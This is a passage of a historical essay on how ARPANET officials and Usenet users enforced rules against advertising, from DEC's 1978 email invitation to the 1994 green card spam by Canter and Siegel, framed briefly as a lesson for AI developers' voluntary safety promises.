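# Why informal sanctions against commercial misuse failed on ARPANET and Usenet, and what this implies for AI developers

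## What were ARPANET and Usenet, and who could use them for business?

ARPANET and Usenet were early computer networks on which advertising counted as misconduct. ARPANET was a research network that the US government opened in 1969 and closed in 1990. Usenet, which a few graduate students started in 1980, is a worldwide set of discussion groups that thousands of separately owned computers copy to one another. Government officials could disconnect an ARPANET site that broke the rules. Usenet had no owner or officials, so its users relied on informal sanctions, which are penalties that members of a community impose without legal authority, such as complaining, shaming, refusing to deal with offenders or excluding them. These sanctions seemed to work until April 1994, when two lawyers advertised across Usenet, ignored the outcry and said they had profited. Similar pressure is much of what holds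 AI companies to their voluntary safety promises today. Whether the older case is a fair guide depends partly on what the old rules were and whom they bound.

### ARPANET

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, built ARPANET so that computers of different makes could exchange data and share programs. On 1 July 1975 it handed daily operation to the Defense Communications Agency (DCA), which ran communications for the military. According to the *ARPANET Information Brochure* (Dennett, Feinler and Perillo, 1985), in the mid-1980s DARPA still paid for the backbone (the shared lines and switches), set policy and approved the sites it sponsored, while a DCA office kept the network running.

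The Defense Communications Agency's *ARPANET Information Brochure* (1978) reserved the network for US government business. A university or company could join only if a government agency sponsored it and showed that no adequate commercial service existed. Joining was also expensive. A site that needed its own switch paid roughly $69,000 for a basic model, and the monthly charge for each switch in fiscal 1978 was $5,988.50.

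Many companies were nevertheless on ARPANET, as Kahin (1990) notes in *Commercialization of the Internet*, the report of a Harvard workshop, but the rules restricted what their staff could do there. An engineer at a defence contractor could use the network for the contracted research but not, as Dennett and colleagues put it, for "private gain or for commercial purposes, such as advertising or recruiting". The official reason had more to do with competition than annoyance. Steven Bellovin, one of Usenet's creators, explains in *The Early History of Usenet, Part VIII* (2019) that the government did not want a network it sponsored to compete with the private data networks then starting up.

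Enforcement began with each site's volunteer Host Administrator, who could bar a user for irresponsible or unauthorised use. When the DCA saw a violation, it notified the site, and it could disconnect the computer if the site did not fix the problem within a reasonable time. When a computer maker emailed an advertisement to ARPANET users in May 1978, it irritated them and also broke the terms of a government facility.

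### Usenet

Usenet developed outside this system. In late 1979 Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, graduate students at Duke University, wanted a way to share announcements among computers at neighbouring universities. Bellovin, then a student at the University of North Carolina, wrote the first version of the software, and the group presented the network at a conference in January 1980. A site could join without a government contract if it had a computer running Unix (an operating system from Bell Labs), a telephone link and an existing member willing to exchange news with it.

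The writer of a Usenet message, called a post or article, labels it with the name of one or more newsgroups, which are discussion groups on set topics, such as sci.crypt for cryptography and misc.kids for child-rearing. The writer's own server stores the post and offers it to the neighbouring servers with which its administrator has agreed to exchange news. Those servers pass it to their neighbours, until most of the network holds a copy. Every post has a unique identifier, so servers can reject duplicates. In most newsgroups nobody checks posts before they go out, though a minority have a moderator who approves each one. Later software added cancel messages, which ask servers to delete a given post, but it did not verify who had sent them, so anyone could forge one.

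The people who received a Usenet post paid to carry it. In the early years, posts travelled by telephone, and Bellovin (2023) recounts in *Netnews* that Duke agreed to call any site that would repay the cost of the calls. Long-distance calls were expensive and disks were small, so every unwanted post cost its recipients money.

This is why it matters how a person posts to several groups. A cross-post is a single article labelled with several newsgroup names. Bellovin's first program kept one copy of it on each server, listed it under every group named, and showed it only once to a person who read several of those groups. Cross-posting could still offend, and guides to good conduct advised against naming more than three or four groups. But a person who posts the same text separately to 1,000 newsgroups creates 1,000 articles, each with its own identifier. The duplicate check does not catch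 them, so each server has to store them all, and a reader of twenty of those groups sees the text twenty times. *Advertising on Usenet* (Furr, 1995), a guide for would-be advertisers, estimated that 1,000 separate posts meant millions of stored copies around the world. Usenet users called this spam, meaning the same message posted too many times, whatever its content. Political tracts and religious warnings could therefore be spam, but an unwelcome advertisement posted only once was not.

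No one controlled Usenet as a whole. Authority lay with site administrators, who each ran a computer on behalf of its owner. *Usenet News*, a chapter of the early 1990s beginner's guide *Zen and the Art of the Internet*, explained that an administrator could do anything the owner tolerated, including cutting off Usenet altogether, but had no control over any other site. A reader who disliked a stranger's posts could appeal to the stranger's administrator. If the stranger was the administrator or owned the machine, the guide advised ignoring the posts and giving up.

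For a time, the managers of the best-connected sites had more influence than other managers because smaller sites got their news through them. Users called this group the "Backbone Cabal", and it was the nearest thing Usenet had to a government. Bellovin writes that it dissolved after complaints that it lacked legitimacy. Cheaper phone calls and faster modems had meanwhile made it easier for sites to get their news elsewhere.

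### Different rules for different networks

Histories of the period often confuse three sets of rules. Official conditions of access were the terms a funder or operator set for a connection, which the operator could enforce by cutting it off. Netiquette was the code of conduct among network users, at first unwritten and later partly written, and only informal sanctions enforced it. Site policy was the set of rules a computer's owner made for its users, which the administrator could enforce by closing accounts. A student posting from a university in 1990 might have been subject to all three.

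Users at the time also mixed up netiquette and official conditions. In a 1991 exchange under the heading *IGNORE THAT HELP WANTED SIGN!*, one person objected to job advertisements in technical newsgroups, arguing that they were off topic and that newsgroups would collapse without self-restraint. Both are points of netiquette. The same person then appealed to official conditions, adding that many newsgroups were linked to mailing lists on the taxpayer-funded internet, whose rules prohibited commercial exploitation. Such links went back to 1980, when Mary Ann Horton, a doctoral student at Berkeley, connected two ARPANET mailing lists to Usenet. Bellovin doubts that the link was strictly permissible. He thinks officials let it pass as an interesting experiment and, since Usenet was non-commercial, did not see it as a threat to private networks.

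Usenet never had a complete ban on business. Its founders intended people to use it for things like used-car advertisements. By 1984 it had a written policy on companies, which Horton (1984) quoted in *MISPLACED product announcement* while defending a post that other users had complained about. A firm could announce each professional product or service once, in a suitable newsgroup, if the announcement was clearly labelled and confined to technical facts. The stated justification was that other people were paying the phone bills, so the announcement had to benefit Usenet as a whole. Inappropriate announcements were "very serious and cause for removing your machine from Usenet". No central operator existed to remove a machine, so neighbouring administrators would have had to stop exchanging news with the site, which makes removal an informal sanction of the refusal-to-deal type.

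The accepted outlets for commercial posts multiplied over the following decade. Computer companies could submit announcements to the moderated group comp.newprod, the biz.* groups were for business, and private sellers had "forsale" groups. Furr told advertisers in 1995 that one brief notice in a relevant newsgroup was usually all right. Immigration lawyers, in his example, could post to the immigration groups but not to one about college football. By then, he conceded, so many people had posted badly that even proper notices got a cool reception.

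This record contradicts the claim in Living Internet's *Usenet Commercialism History* that Usenet, protected by government policy, carried only non-commercial traffic until 1994. "No commercial use" banned all selling on ARPANET, but on Usenet it meant something closer to selling briefly, once and in the right place. People who complained about breaches on Usenet objected mostly to volume and irrelevance.

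### How business got onto the internet

The government retired ARPANET in 1990. By then, research traffic had largely moved to NSFNET, a faster network linking regional and campus networks. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science in the United States, had set it up in the mid-1980s. NSFNET had its own acceptable use policy, and Partan (1992), in *Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, circulated the text as of February 1992. The policy allowed use of the backbone for "open research and education in and among US research and instructional institutions", and for companies' research arms when they were doing open scholarly work. Any other use was "not acceptable". Companies could announce new products "for use in research or instruction", but the policy barred "advertising of any kind".

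The policy applied only to the NSFNET backbone, and the NSF expected the networks that connected to it to write their own. It didn't cover an advertisement sent by telephone from one company's Usenet server to another's. The wording also differed between versions. In the one Partan circulated, for-profit institutions needed an exemption to use the backbone at all, while in another version of NSF's *acceptable use policy* the clause covers only for-profit activities.

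Evidence about enforcement is thin and consists mostly of memories. Inbar (2009), in *Enforcement of NSFNET's Acceptable Use Policy*, recalled that around 1991 customers of The World, a Massachusetts firm that was among the first to sell internet accounts to the public, could not reach large parts of the internet because the NSFNET backbone would not carry their traffic. Staff at the company blamed the acceptable use policy, though Inbar had no other confirmation, and users found ways around the block. If the recollection is right, the NSF's rule had a technical barrier behind it that netiquette lacked. Charles Brownstein (2009), a former NSF official, called the policy "a slippery construct" in *A Ridiculous Failure of Critical Infrastructure* and said its main use was to ward off political trouble. The two accounts can both be true, since an agency may block an obvious case and leave the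 rest alone.

The arrival of commercial providers changed the situation. A provider connects users to a network, and until the late 1980s nearly all providers were universities, laboratories or employers. According to Bellovin, UUNET, founded by the manager of a major Usenet relay site, became the first commercial internet provider in the United States, although Kahin still listed it as a nonprofit corporation in 1990. By then Performance Systems International (PSI) was also selling connections on both coasts. Both could use the NSFNET backbone free of charge, in principle only for academic purposes. Traffic on the backbone was growing by 15–20% a month or more, enough to increase it five- to ninefold in a year. UUNET had little reason to police what it carried, because it charged by the minute and, according to *Usenet News*, refusing traffic because of its content would endanger the company's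 legal status.

The NSF loosened its terms in steps. Until mid-1990 any use of the backbone had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". The interim policy of June 1990 instead required it to support research and education in and among academic institutions. The wording changed only slightly, but Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, remembered that it was enough for providers to stop asking prospective customers what their research purpose was. In 1991 several providers set up the Commercial Internet Exchange, where they could pass traffic to one another without using the government backbone, and the policy mattered less and less after that. Yarroll (2006), in *More NSFNet AUP documents*, says it lasted until 1994, relying on an account that gave no citations. The NSF shut down the backbone in April 1995.

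ARPANET's ban on advertising was still in place when the government closed the network, so it did not collapse under pressure from advertisers. The NSF let the narrower rule on ARPANET's successor lapse once private networks could take over. Usenet's netiquette had no such end date. Hambridge and Lunde (1999), in *DON'T SPEW*, a guide to dealing with spam, observed that users had developed their etiquette while the internet was largely off-limits to business, and that newcomers did not fully adopt it when the restriction ended.

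From 1993, consumer online services, which had sold households dial-up access to their own private forums, began to open Usenet to their subscribers, bringing in a great many newcomers. These people had no department head or laboratory manager above them, and their provider was a company they paid. Usenet had also grown. Bellovin had designed the software for one or two articles a day from at most 100 sites. Salus (2015), a historian of Unix, says Usenet passed 100 sites and 25 articles a day within a year, though other histories give 50 sites.

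| Date | Size of Usenet |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 sites |
| Summer 1980 | about 7 sites |
| Early 1981 | 50 to 100 sites |
| 1983 | more than 500 sites, about 50 articles a day |
| 1984 | 940 sites |
| November 1995 | millions of users |
| January 1998 | about 554,000 articles a day |

The 1995 figure comes from Furr, who gave it with a warning to advertisers. He wrote that many of Usenet's customs dated from the years when most sites were universities, but that users were just as angry when someone broke them.

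## Why did the ban on advertising hold on ARPANET and early Usenet?

The ban held on ARPANET because most users disapproved of advertising and officials could go to the employer of anyone who tried it. Usenet had no officials, but for most of the 1980s its users also answered to a university or employer. The evidence is better for ARPANET, where the original messages from one case survive, than for Usenet, where accounts of enforcement are mostly memories written down decades later.

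### The advertisement of May 1978

In the ARPANET case, Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wanted to promote the new DECSYSTEM-20 computers, which came with ARPANET software built in. DEC, a Massachusetts company and then the leading maker of minicomputers, had few contacts on the West Coast, so he planned presentations in Los Angeles and San Mateo, California, for 9 and 11 May. About 26 years later he told the trade magazine Datamation that phoning everyone was too hard and printed invitations were too slow and expensive. His colleague Carl Gartley typed in the West Coast addresses from ARPANET's printed user directory for an email invitation. Kalat's *Nervous System*, a consultant's short history, puts the number of recipients at 397.

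*Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the messages and adds notes from Templeton's interview with Thuerk. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses, and the rest spilled into the body of the message, above the invitation. A user at the University of Utah complained that the mailing had shut down his computer, although Thuerk said only three copies went there and the disk must have been nearly full already. Thuerk had expected some trouble and warned his boss. "I knew I was pushing the envelope," he said in a profile that Zeus News carried. But he told Templeton that he had done nothing wrong, because a computer with ARPANET software was real news to ARPANET users.

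The message arrived on 3 May. The next day Major Raymond Czahor, who managed ARPANET for the Defense Communications Agency (DCA), wrote that he had already received several complaints. He asked Elizabeth "Jake" Feinler, of the centre that published the directory, to forward a notice to every recipient and to the contact person at every site. The notice called the advertisement a "flagrant violation" of the rule that reserved the network for government business. The DCA also phoned Thuerk's boss, a former Air Force officer. Thuerk told Datamation that the agency had forbidden him to do it again and threatened to take measures if he did, and that some users had also rung his manager to complain.

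Czahor also admitted that his office could not enforce the policy alone. He wrote that the office was "dependent on" the agencies that sponsored sites and on the liaisons, and he told them to explain the policy to their users. In this case informal and official pressure worked together. Users complained to the DCA, the DCA put pressure on the company, and the company restrained its employee.

### The debate among users

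Users then argued about the case on MsgGroup, a mailing list about email. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd* describes the reaction as "swift and highly negative", but opinion in the surviving messages is more divided.

Feinler, who stressed that she was giving her own opinion, defended the ban as a matter of fairness. Many companies wanted access to ARPANET and could not get it. If the few with access could advertise to such a select market, they would have an unfair advantage over the rest. She objected to job advertisements for the same reason, since employers outside the network could not reach its highly trained users. To people who complained of censorship, she replied that the DCA had asked users to deal with the matter themselves, and warned that otherwise they would end up with controls that were a nuisance to everyone.

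Mark Crispin, at Stanford, agreed that advertising had no place on ARPANET and accused DEC of abusing the directory, but he was unsure where to draw the line. He would not have minded an email about DEC's products that had more technical detail and less of a sales pitch. Usenet's written policy of 1984 drew a similar line. He also wondered whether Feinler's rule would stop someone from asking a contact at another site about a job. He predicted that nobody would be able to prevent junk mail on a commercial network, and that the only remedy might be a command to delete it.

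Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who later founded the free software movement, objected to the ban. He had not received the advertisement, but he already got plenty of dull mail, including birth announcements, and thought a demonstration might at least be interesting. He thought job offers over the network did some good and very little harm. He also rejected Feinler's warning, arguing that people who disagreed with a rule should not impose it on themselves for fear that someone else might. He doubted that outsiders could force censorship on a site that did not want it.

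After a colleague forwarded him the advertisement, Stallman partly retracted his position. He wrote that he would have minded it after all, because nobody should send a message with a header that long, "no matter what it is about". He did not take back his remarks about job offers or self-censorship. All three disliked DEC's message, but only Feinler and Crispin objected to it as advertising.

### Why did nobody repeat it?

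Thuerk told Datamation that the mailing brought in $10 million to $12 million in sales over the next several years, but the figure is his own claim and varies between accounts. Kalat gives more than $12 million, and an online biography, *Gary Thuerk*, says he claimed $13 million to $14 million. Thuerk estimated that about forty people came to the presentations. Some of them would probably have bought the computers anyway, because many recipients worked on machines running TENEX, an operating system written for an earlier DEC computer, and the invitation presented the new models as its successors.

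Even a small part of that sum would have been a very good return on a few days' typing, yet there is no clear record of another mass advertisement on ARPANET. Templeton thinks the angry reaction probably prevented a repeat. In a later essay, *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam* (2003), he credits the policy, which he says was well enough known to keep significant spam away for many years. Thuerk's explanation, in Datamation, is that it took people 10 or 15 years to realise how cheaply they could advertise by email.

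Thuerk's explanation cannot account for DEC's restraint, because DEC had just seen how cheap mass email was. After the warning he wrote to people one at a time, mostly in answer to inquiries, so the reprimand seems to have changed what the company did. DEC also had a lot to lose, because the agency threatening it ran the network that many of its customers depended on. It is hard to tell whether other companies feared punishment or simply had no interest in advertising there. The audience was small enough to list in a printed directory, and few firms outside the computer industry had anything to sell to it. If DEC kept its results to itself, other firms also had no success to copy.

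There may have been a second case. In *Free Speech and ARPAnet?*, a thread on an internet history mailing list, Partridge (2015) recalled that a vendor's representative was reprimanded in 1984 for emailing out a list of products, but he could not remember the vendor's name. John Levine asked whether this was really the DEC case of 1978. Partridge, who had joined the network only in 1983, conceded that he might have heard the DEC story from others, or that it might have influenced his memory of a milder incident. His recollection is therefore weak evidence of a second advertisement or of continued enforcement.

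### What officials let pass

Other memories from the 2015 thread suggest that officials took business use more seriously than most other breaches. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, recalled that a job offer on an ARPANET mailing list led to "a major warning" about abuse of a research facility. John Day, by contrast, knew of no one whom officials had reprimanded for anything. He said the rules existed to keep bureaucrats happy and the reality was "benign neglect", with people organising parties and playing jokes over the network. Day later noted that Janet Abbate's history of the internet describes "rather draconian rules" from the DCA in the early 1980s, so strictness may have varied over time.

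Much personal use went unpunished. *Talking Headers*, a chapter from a popular history of ARPANET, tells how the computer scientist Leonard Kleinrock used the network to retrieve a razor from another country, and mentions rumours of one or two drug deals. Mailing lists for science fiction fans and wine lovers had no obvious connection with government business either. According to *The Evolution of ARPANET email* (Hardy, 1996), the busiest lists sometimes threatened to jam the network. Administrators let them continue after users argued that the heavy traffic was a useful research problem. Noel Chiappa likewise remembered that officials half-accepted the science fiction list because it tested how much load the network could carry.

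Unlike a chat about novels, an advertisement gave a company an advantage over its competitors. This difference fits both Feinler's argument and the government's wish not to compete with private networks. It also meant that officials were enforcing a rule many users already supported, so they needed few reprimands. Hardy compares the early ARPANET to a small town, where people knew one another professionally and knew how to behave. Nigel Roberts, who first connected in 1978 and later worked at DEC, had always understood that business use was strictly forbidden, but he could not point to a definitive statement of the rule. Although the DCA had put it in print in 1978, he had presumably picked it up from the people around him.

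Universities could be questioned about the users they authorised even when nobody was selling anything. Partridge described a student who, around 1985, tried to warn his campus about a local network failure but accidentally sent the warning to logged-in users across ARPANET, including parts of the Defense Department. Before anyone found the software fault that caused the mistake, officials wanted to know whether the student was an authorised user and, if so, why his university had authorised him.

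### Enforcement on Usenet

The most common sanction on Usenet was public rebuke. *The Early History of Usenet, Part VI* (Bellovin, 2019) describes a man who claimed to be an officer of a pro-paedophilia organisation and began posting to misc.kids, the child-rearing group, in the late 1980s. Hostile replies made him stop posting, though nothing could stop him from reading the group. Users also relied on social pressure against a neo-Nazi and against people who provoked quarrels in a newsgroup for gay users, but Bellovin does not say whether it silenced them.

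The best testimony that rebukes also restrained advertising comes from Ofer Inbar, who got internet access at Brandeis University in January 1990. In the 2015 thread, he recalled that people used the network for fun and joked that it was all research, but mostly obeyed the rule against commercial use. Some people tested the rule, but he said peer pressure made commercial speech "effectively restricted, even if not completely". He was describing the internet and Usenet together, so the official limits on the NSFNET backbone may also have restrained advertising.

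Users could also write to the offender's site administrator, as guides advised. In the early years, Bellovin says, the norms were to some extent self-enforcing, because a school or employer "could come down on" anyone who went too far. More generally, Levine says, nearly everyone understood that they could lose their connection if they annoyed people, because the arrangement was so fragile. Usenet was an unfunded project on machines that had other jobs to do, and most of its phone costs were hidden in corporate budgets, particularly at Bell Labs.

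Readers could also protect themselves. From the mid-1980s, some newsreading programs let a user keep a "kill file", a list of subjects or authors to skip. Kill files spared readers unwanted posts, much as Crispin's delete command would have done, but they didn't punish the sender, and servers still had to carry the posts.

Users also refrained from some easy forms of abuse. Usenet's founders announced in 1980 that it would be "straightforward" to find out who had abused the network, but their software did not check who had sent a message. Bellovin says it was trivial to make a post appear to come from a distant site. Cancel messages could also be forged. Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix, told Bellovin in 1982 that the new version of the software was "a tool of the devil", yet people used that version for a long time before anyone abused cancel messages on a large scale. Since a careful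 forger had little reason to fear an angry employer, this restraint suggests that many users believed in the norms.

### The backbone sites and the Great Renaming

The administrators of the best-connected sites had a stronger sanction, because they could refuse to pass on a newsgroup. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist, brought them together on a mailing list in 1983. In a 1990 email that Living Internet reproduces, he wrote that he had expected backbone sites to be well connected, willing to carry the mainstream groups and committed to reliable software. Usenet depended heavily on these few machines, according to Bumgarner's *The Great Renaming FAQ*. Nearly all news from the West Coast passed through one AT&T computer in Illinois, and when it went down, posts arrived late or expired on the way. A computer in Virginia, managed by Rick Adams, was the only link between the United States and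 Europe. DEC, the company behind the 1978 advertisement, supplied news to many sites.

Although all Usenet sites were equal in theory, a newsgroup that every backbone site refused would hardly have spread beyond its home region, as Bellovin explains in *The Early History of Usenet, Part IX* (2019). The backbone was in effect a chokepoint, a service that many people need and few supply.

The administrators used this power most visibly in the Great Renaming, which ran from July 1986 to March 1987. Traffic had outgrown the old system, which sorted groups by how posts entered them (open to all, moderated, or copied from ARPANET mailing lists) rather than by subject. According to Bumgarner, European sites were also refusing to pay for quarrelsome groups such as net.flame and net.religion. Adams proposed moving such groups under a new heading, talk, so that he could exclude them all from a site's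 feed with one entry in a settings file. People took notice only after he threatened to quit Usenet. Bellovin remembers the general load as a cause of the renaming, but not the European bills.

The backbone administrators settled on seven main headings: comp, misc, news, rec, sci, soc and talk. Everyone knew that a group under talk would reach fewer sites, so members of the Jewish religion group chose the name soc.culture.jewish over talk.religion.jewish. Protests brought a dozen or two changes to the list, but the administrators answered complaints about their power with a "golden rule" that whoever had the gold made the rules. They were paying the phone bills, so they would not carry groups they disliked. Matthew Wiener, a user at the time whom Bumgarner quotes, remembered them as quite reasonable.

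The backbone administrators' control did not last long. On 7 May 1987 Brian Reid, John Gilmore and Gordon Moffett met for dinner in Mountain View, California, and planned a distribution system that would avoid the backbone. Reid disliked the name the administrators wanted for his recipe group, and Gilmore objected when they refused to create a group about drugs. Bumgarner reports that Reid and Gilmore linked their home computers to each other and to a machine called amdahl, and promised to pass along everything under a new heading, alt. Reid also quietly added alt to the groups carried by a DEC machine he managed. In April 1988, after an attempt to create soc.sex failed, he set up alt.sex.

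The new groups spread because sites no longer depended on the backbone for their news, especially once the internet could carry Usenet traffic. Users were also voting on new groups, so the administrators' opinions carried less weight. UUNET, which Adams later founded, sold news delivery and so had "every reason" to carry all of alt, as *The Great Renaming FAQ* puts it. The backbone administrators' mailing list closed in late 1988 after an internal quarrel, according to the Jargon File's entry *backbone cabal*.

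The backbone's power probably did little to stop advertising. The disputes Bellovin and Bumgarner describe were about cost, volume and subjects such as sex and drugs, and neither mentions a backbone site cutting off an advertiser. The restraint on advertising also lasted longer than the backbone group, if Inbar's memory of 1990 is right.

### How informal were the sanctions?

On ARPANET the strongest sanction was official. Complaints from users started the 1978 case, but the threat that DEC obeyed came from a government agency. DEC seems to have received only a warning, and Thuerk kept selling computers.

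Usenet relied more on informal sanctions, but institutions backed some of them. Bellovin writes that people in university departments and corporate laboratories were not "inherently better behaved", but were more open to "pressure from above". He describes no student or employee who lost an account, so it is unclear how often anyone applied that pressure. On his own first day at Bell Labs in 1982, a manager three levels above him said hello and mentioned having seen his "flames", or angry posts, on Usenet. He took it as a warning that his online behaviour could affect him at work.

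Employers also affected what administrators dared to carry. Bumgarner says many administrators opposed a drugs group because their bosses might notice it and end their access to Usenet. Bellovin thinks this fear was more common at smaller sites, since managers at the backbone sites knew about Usenet and willingly paid for it. Where the fear was justified, one person's misconduct could end a whole site's connection, which gave the other users there a reason to object.

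People who owned their machines had no such manager to fear. Reid and Gilmore already had home computers in 1987, and they used them to distribute recipes and talk about drugs, not to advertise. A few independent owners did not threaten the norm against advertising as long as they agreed with it. That agreement became harder to count on as the network grew because, as Bellovin notes, a larger network was bound to contain more people who misbehaved.

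## What happened when two lawyers advertised across Usenet in 1994?

On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married immigration lawyers in Arizona, posted the same advertisement separately to about 5,000 newsgroups or more. Over the next few months several internet providers cut them off, strangers jammed their phones and a volunteer deleted their next round of posts. They did not apologise. They said they had made $100,000, and they wrote a book teaching others to advertise online. The outcome was different for a man who had posted a non-commercial message to more than a thousand groups three months before their advertisement.

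### The religious message of January

On the evening of 17 January 1994, Clarence Thomas, a systems administrator at Andrews University, a Seventh-day Adventist school in Michigan, posted a three-page message headed "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon". It began with that day's earthquake in Los Angeles, floods in Europe and the war in the former Yugoslavia. Alan Morgan replied the same evening in comp.lang.c, a group for programmers.

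*What goes around, comes around* (Robinson, 1994) circulated the campus news report on what followed. Thomas had posted to between 1,200 and 1,500 newsgroups. Complaints reached the university from the American East Coast within an hour and from other countries within four hours, and it received more than 1,200 in all. Some of the people who complained wanted the university to dismiss Thomas and threatened its internet connection if it did not. Church members also called, worried about the church's reputation. The university suspended Thomas for a week without network access and decided to apologise over the internet. According to the report, Thomas had broken the unwritten rules but no law.

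Subscribers to com-priv, a mailing list about commercialising the internet, disagreed about why people were angry. Ed Tully thought people objected to the religious content, since others posted widely without punishment. Stroup (1994), in *Andrews Univ. & C. Thomas*, disliked the method but supported Thomas's right to use it. Alan Barrett replied that the offence was posting a separate copy of a long message to more than 1,000 groups and lists. The complaints partly support Barrett, because some writers said they agreed with the message and objected only to how Thomas had delivered it. Daniel Bidwell, who looked after the university's network connection, said nobody would have noticed if Thomas had posted only to a religious group.

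Thomas, like most Usenet users of the 1980s, had an employer whom strangers could embarrass. Canter and Siegel worked for themselves.

### The advertisement of 12 April

The best record of the April case is *Green Card Ad file (long!)*, a set of documents that Burk (1994) forwarded to com-priv three days after the posts. The lawyers' provider was Internet Direct, a small Phoenix company, and one of its customers had compiled the file. The file contains the advertisement, the company's notices, its customer contract and some correspondence.

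The advertisement was about the "green card lottery", in which the US government gave 55,000 permanent residence permits to applicants from eligible countries. The ad warned that the 1994 lottery might be the last and that applicants faced a strict June deadline. It invited readers to write for free information and did not mention a fee. The firm charged $95 for one person or $145 for a couple, according to K.K. Campbell, whose interview with Siegel was reprinted in Computer underground Digest's *Cu Digest, #6.89* (October 1994). Entering the lottery was free. Applicants only had to mail a card with their name and address, according to a Wired article quoted in Greenspun's *30th anniversary of spam?*.

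Time's *Battle for the Soul of the Internet*, published that July, reports that Canter sent the posts from a personal computer in the couple's spare bedroom, using a program called Masspost. The program created a separate article for each newsgroup instead of cross-posting a single one. Campbell said the job took less than 90 minutes.

Contemporary counts of the newsgroups vary:

- Internet Direct gave "almost 5,000", which was every group available from its site.
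- Time gave some 5,500.
- Campbell and Washington Technology's *Death of a Culture?* (1994) gave about 6,000.
- The New York Times of 19 April, which Greenspun quotes, gave more than 9,000.

Usenet had no master list of newsgroups that could settle the count. Each administrator chose which groups to carry, and some groups existed only at one institution. Moderated groups would have shown the advertisement only if their moderators had approved it. George Herbert, writing on 14 April, described "5000-odd" separate postings to almost all the unmoderated groups. The Times counted the addresses on Canter's list, which may have included many groups that his provider's server did not carry. Internet Direct's count deserves the most weight because the posts entered Usenet through its server.

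### Angry mail and the closed account

Complaints began within minutes. Andrew Mossberg, a network administrator in Miami, found the advertisement in a newsgroup about file-sharing software and wrote that afternoon to Internet Direct, the lawyers' provider. Many others wrote to the lawyers, whose mailbox was on Internet Direct's computers, so the company had to handle that mail too. By the next day it had received more than 100 megabytes of mail, and the load on its machines was five times the previous peak. Its system administrator, Jeff Wheelhouse, told the New York Times that the machines crashed at least 15 times before staff stopped counting. Washington Technology put the total at more than 35,000 messages.

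The mail did little direct harm to Canter and Siegel, but it disrupted service for Internet Direct's other customers and gave the company a strong reason to act. Time reported that the company closed the lawyers' account after three days, but correspondence in Burk's file shows that it had done so by the morning of 13 April. The company apologised to Usenet sites around the world for the cost, ordered better equipment and began rewriting its contract to make customers liable for such posts. It also published the lawyers' phone number, fax number and street address and urged angry users to contact them directly.

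Many users complained, and some went further. Strangers sent the lawyers blank faxes and signed them up for hundreds of magazine subscriptions, and someone programmed a machine to call their office 40 times a night. A 16-year-old threatened to burn the office down. Siegel complained to Campbell that the press was gentle with people who were "doing illegal acts". She had a point, since the threats and jammed phone lines were more plainly unlawful than the advertisement.

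### The threat to sue

Internet Direct's contract required the company's written consent for any advertising and its approval for mass mailings. The lawyers, who had not returned the copy the company sent them, answered that they had never signed it and had only an "implied contract". They threatened to sue for $250,000 if the company blocked their mail. George Wood, the customer who compiled the file, thought that sum might be several times what the company was worth.

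Canter and Siegel later came to Internet Direct's offices with two other lawyers to demand their account back, according to Campbell. The company refused, and they never sued.

They also threatened Joel Furr, who later wrote the guide for advertisers on Usenet. In August 1994 Furr planned a non-profit T-shirt reading "Green Card Lawyers: Spamming The Globe". Canter warned him of "consequences", and Furr, who could not afford a lawsuit, dropped the phrase. After he described the threat online, several people offered him money or free legal help. Mike Godwin, chief lawyer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, told him the threats were empty. Furr printed the original design, and again no lawsuit followed.

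### Refusals by other providers

Mossberg wrote on 13 April that Canter had done the same thing less than three months earlier through another provider, which had ended his contract. Herbert identified that provider as Netcom, a Californian company. So when the lawyers opened another account, they already knew that mass posting could get it closed.

On 20 May Netcom announced that it had cancelled Canter's service. In a statement reproduced in Techdirt's *Usenet Has To Figure Out How To Deal With Spam*, the company said it had previously cautioned him for abusing its system. It cited his public plans to keep advertising on Usenet and to post advertisements for other firms, and said, "We do not choose to be the provider that will carry his messages." Netcom's president, John Whalen, compared the company to a restaurant that may turn away a customer without shoes. Two other providers, Pipeline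 and Performance Systems, also announced that they were cutting off the lawyers.

These refusals inconvenienced the couple but did not keep them offline. They posted again in June, and in August Canter was writing to Furr from Siegel's account at yet another provider. By the end of that month their new marketing company, Cybersell, had its own web server. As Time observed, nobody could permanently remove anyone from the internet. Each provider could refuse only its own service, and by 1994 dozens of small businesses were selling connections for $10 to $30 a month.

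### Publicity

Public shaming on Usenet drew national press coverage, which gave the lawyers a much larger audience. The New York Times covered them within a week. When the CBS Evening News covered them on 22 May, they were still saying that they would keep advertising and help other businesses do the same, as December (1994) noted in the magazine column *From the Nets*. By Campbell's scornful account, CNN interviewed Canter as a business pioneer, and he boasted there that he would do it again. He told the Times that many callers wanted to learn how to do it.

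Both sides blamed the Times reporter, Peter Lewis. Siegel told Campbell that Lewis had begun as an objective journalist and turned against the couple after angry users filled his mailbox. Perry Metzger, writing to a cryptography mailing list in January 1995, thought Lewis should take some responsibility for "perpetuating" the couple. It is hard to know how much business the coverage brought, but by then they were selling marketing advice, and notoriety helped them. They had set up Cybersell in early May, and HarperCollins had agreed to publish their book, *How to Make a Fortune on the Information Superhighway*.

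### The June posts

In June the lawyers posted another advertisement to about 1,000 newsgroups. Arnt Gulbrandsen, a Norwegian programmer, had written a program that looked for their mass postings and issued cancel messages. It deleted the new posts within minutes, according to History of Information's *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"*. Of all the sanctions, this one did the most to stop an advertisement from reaching readers, and it didn't need the lawyers' consent or their provider's help. Siegel told Campbell that a conspiracy had chosen Gulbrandsen as its "front man".

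### Was the advertisement free speech?

Canter defended the posts by arguing that the internet was a public forum. He told the New York Times that as long as anyone had access, users "have to accept anything that comes into it". Siegel told Campbell that a genuine defender of free speech would have supported the couple even if they disliked the message.

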